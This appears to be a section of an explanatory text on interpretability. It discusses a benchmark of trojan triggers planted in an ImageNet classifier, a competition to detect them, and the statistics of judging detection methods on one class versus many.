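Adebayo and colleagues tested a few cues in depth. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) instead built a benchmark by planting 12 cues in one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They call the cues trojans, another word for backdoors, but made them visible to people. They chose each trojan's target class at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

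| Trigger | Example | How often it worked | Did people find it with the help of some method by 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% | Yes |
| Style of the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% | No |
| Natural object | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% | Yes |

They tried to make sure that the network would learn the planted cue. For example, they blurred the edges of the patches so that it couldn't just respond to any sharp outline. Without such precautions, the network might use a different cue.

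The first test covered 16 methods that make pixel maps, using images that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. Sensitivity to edges may also explain the false alarms in the dog experiment, because a tag has strong edges whether or not the network uses it.

Nine other methods generate or select images that push the network towards the target class, without being given any pictures of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Those who saw the images from all nine did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

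Casper and colleagues found the ten units in the last hidden layer that raised the target class's score most, and generated an image for each. These images helped people less than images generated for the class score itself, probably because the trigger's effect is spread over several units and most of the ten respond to ordinary features of the class. This suggests that studying single units may be a poor way to explain a class.

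Casper and colleagues then turned the benchmark into a competition, which ended in March 2024. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four more natural-object triggers, which were kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries. One method trained an image generator to make patches that fool the network. It set a new record and identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

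*TextCAVs* (2024) describes another entry that identified all four, although it came third at helping people recognise the known triggers. The method works like TCAV but gets each concept from a word instead of a set of pictures, so an expert can quickly try many guesses. Two other entries identified three triggers each, and one identified a single trigger. These results are impressive because the triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of pictures.

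The entrants had two kinds of help that someone examining an ordinary class would not have. They knew which classes to look at, and both methods that found all four triggers could compare the trojaned network with a clean one. A concept that affects only the trojaned network is an obvious candidate for a trigger. A network that learned to associate hummingbirds with feeders from its normal training data has no clean copy to compare it with.

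Scoring guesses against one chosen cue also gives no credit for finding another real one, as with SpRAy and the background colours of faces. For the trojan that made potted plants trigger "punching bag", one entrant guessed boxing gloves. This counted as wrong, but boxing gloves are a very plausible natural cue for punching bags.

### How much one class can prove

Suppose a method finds the planted cue in one class. If it works on a share $p$ of classes, the chance of this success on a randomly chosen class is $p$. A method that works on only 5% of classes would therefore pass one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level one success rules out only success rates below 5%. After $n$ successes on $n$ random classes, the lowest rate that we can't rule out is

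$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes without a failure | Success rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% |
| 4 | Below 47% |
| 10 | Below 74% |
| 20 | Below 86% |
| 59 | Below 95% |

The lower bound on a method's success rate is 86% if it finds the planted cue in all 20 classes and 78% if it misses one. A method that misses half of all secret triggers could still find all four in the test.

The calculation assumes that someone drew the classes at random and reported every result. If a method works on 5% of classes and a researcher tries it on 20, there is a 64% chance of at least one success. Reporting only that class would make a poor method look good. This can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally write about the classes where they found something. The horse class became the standard example because it had a copyright tag. It's a good demonstration, but it doesn't help us estimate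 how often the method would find a cue in other classes.

A random sample also only represents the population it came from. A test on twenty random ImageNet classes with a pasted emoji could show that a method finds pasted emojis in that network, but it would provide little evidence about picture styles, where every method in the trojan benchmark failed. Anthony (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods for detecting unusual pictures, and most became significantly worse when an unexpected object differed from the region that the classifier uses. With skin lesions, for instance, a common method detected red ink marks better than green ones, because red is closer to the colour of a lesion. In some layers of the network, red ink lost its advantage over black and purple, so a result from one colour in one layer might not hold for other colours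 or layers.

Planted cues are often simpler than natural ones. They usually have a clear boundary, and they are either present or absent. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations, so trojans may be much easier to find than real faults. The evidence partly supports this, since activation clustering was nearly perfect on planted backdoors and failed on backdoors that had arisen naturally. However, a cue's strength doesn't fully determine whether people find it. People found the natural-object trojans even though these worked less than half the time, and nobody found the style trojans, which worked almost every time. A natural object such as a fork is easy to recognise in a generated picture and has a name, which probably matters more to a person than how often it changes the label.

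Tests of this kind also need classes without a planted cue, because a method that reports a cue in every class would find every planted one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 classes have a serious spurious cue, and a method finds all 50 but also wrongly reports one in 10% of the other classes. About two thirds of its 145 reports would be wrong. The pixel maps that highlighted a tag the classifier ignored would do worse.

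There is still a strong case for studying one class in depth. A single class is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that a bright region on a pixel map shows what the network relies on. Studying one class can also support a strong conclusion about that class. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation of the digit classifier on thousands of pictures, and studying only one network doesn't weaken what they found about it. If a hospital wants to know whether its classifier detects collapsed lungs or chest drains, the success rate on other classes is hardly relevant.

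Studying one class in depth also reveals problems that a success rate would hide. Twenty quick tests might show that a method finds the right cue 18 times, but not whether the cue acts through the units the method identified. Checking that requires ablating and patching those units and examining the pictures that keep their label anyway, which is slow work even for one class. It makes sense to do this first, while the method is still changing, and run the broader test afterwards. For backdoors, ARC suggests making the test harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses the backdoor. A researcher looking for routes could do much the same by developing the method on one class, fixing all its settings, and then letting someone else draw 20 classes at random and decide which of them get a planted cue.
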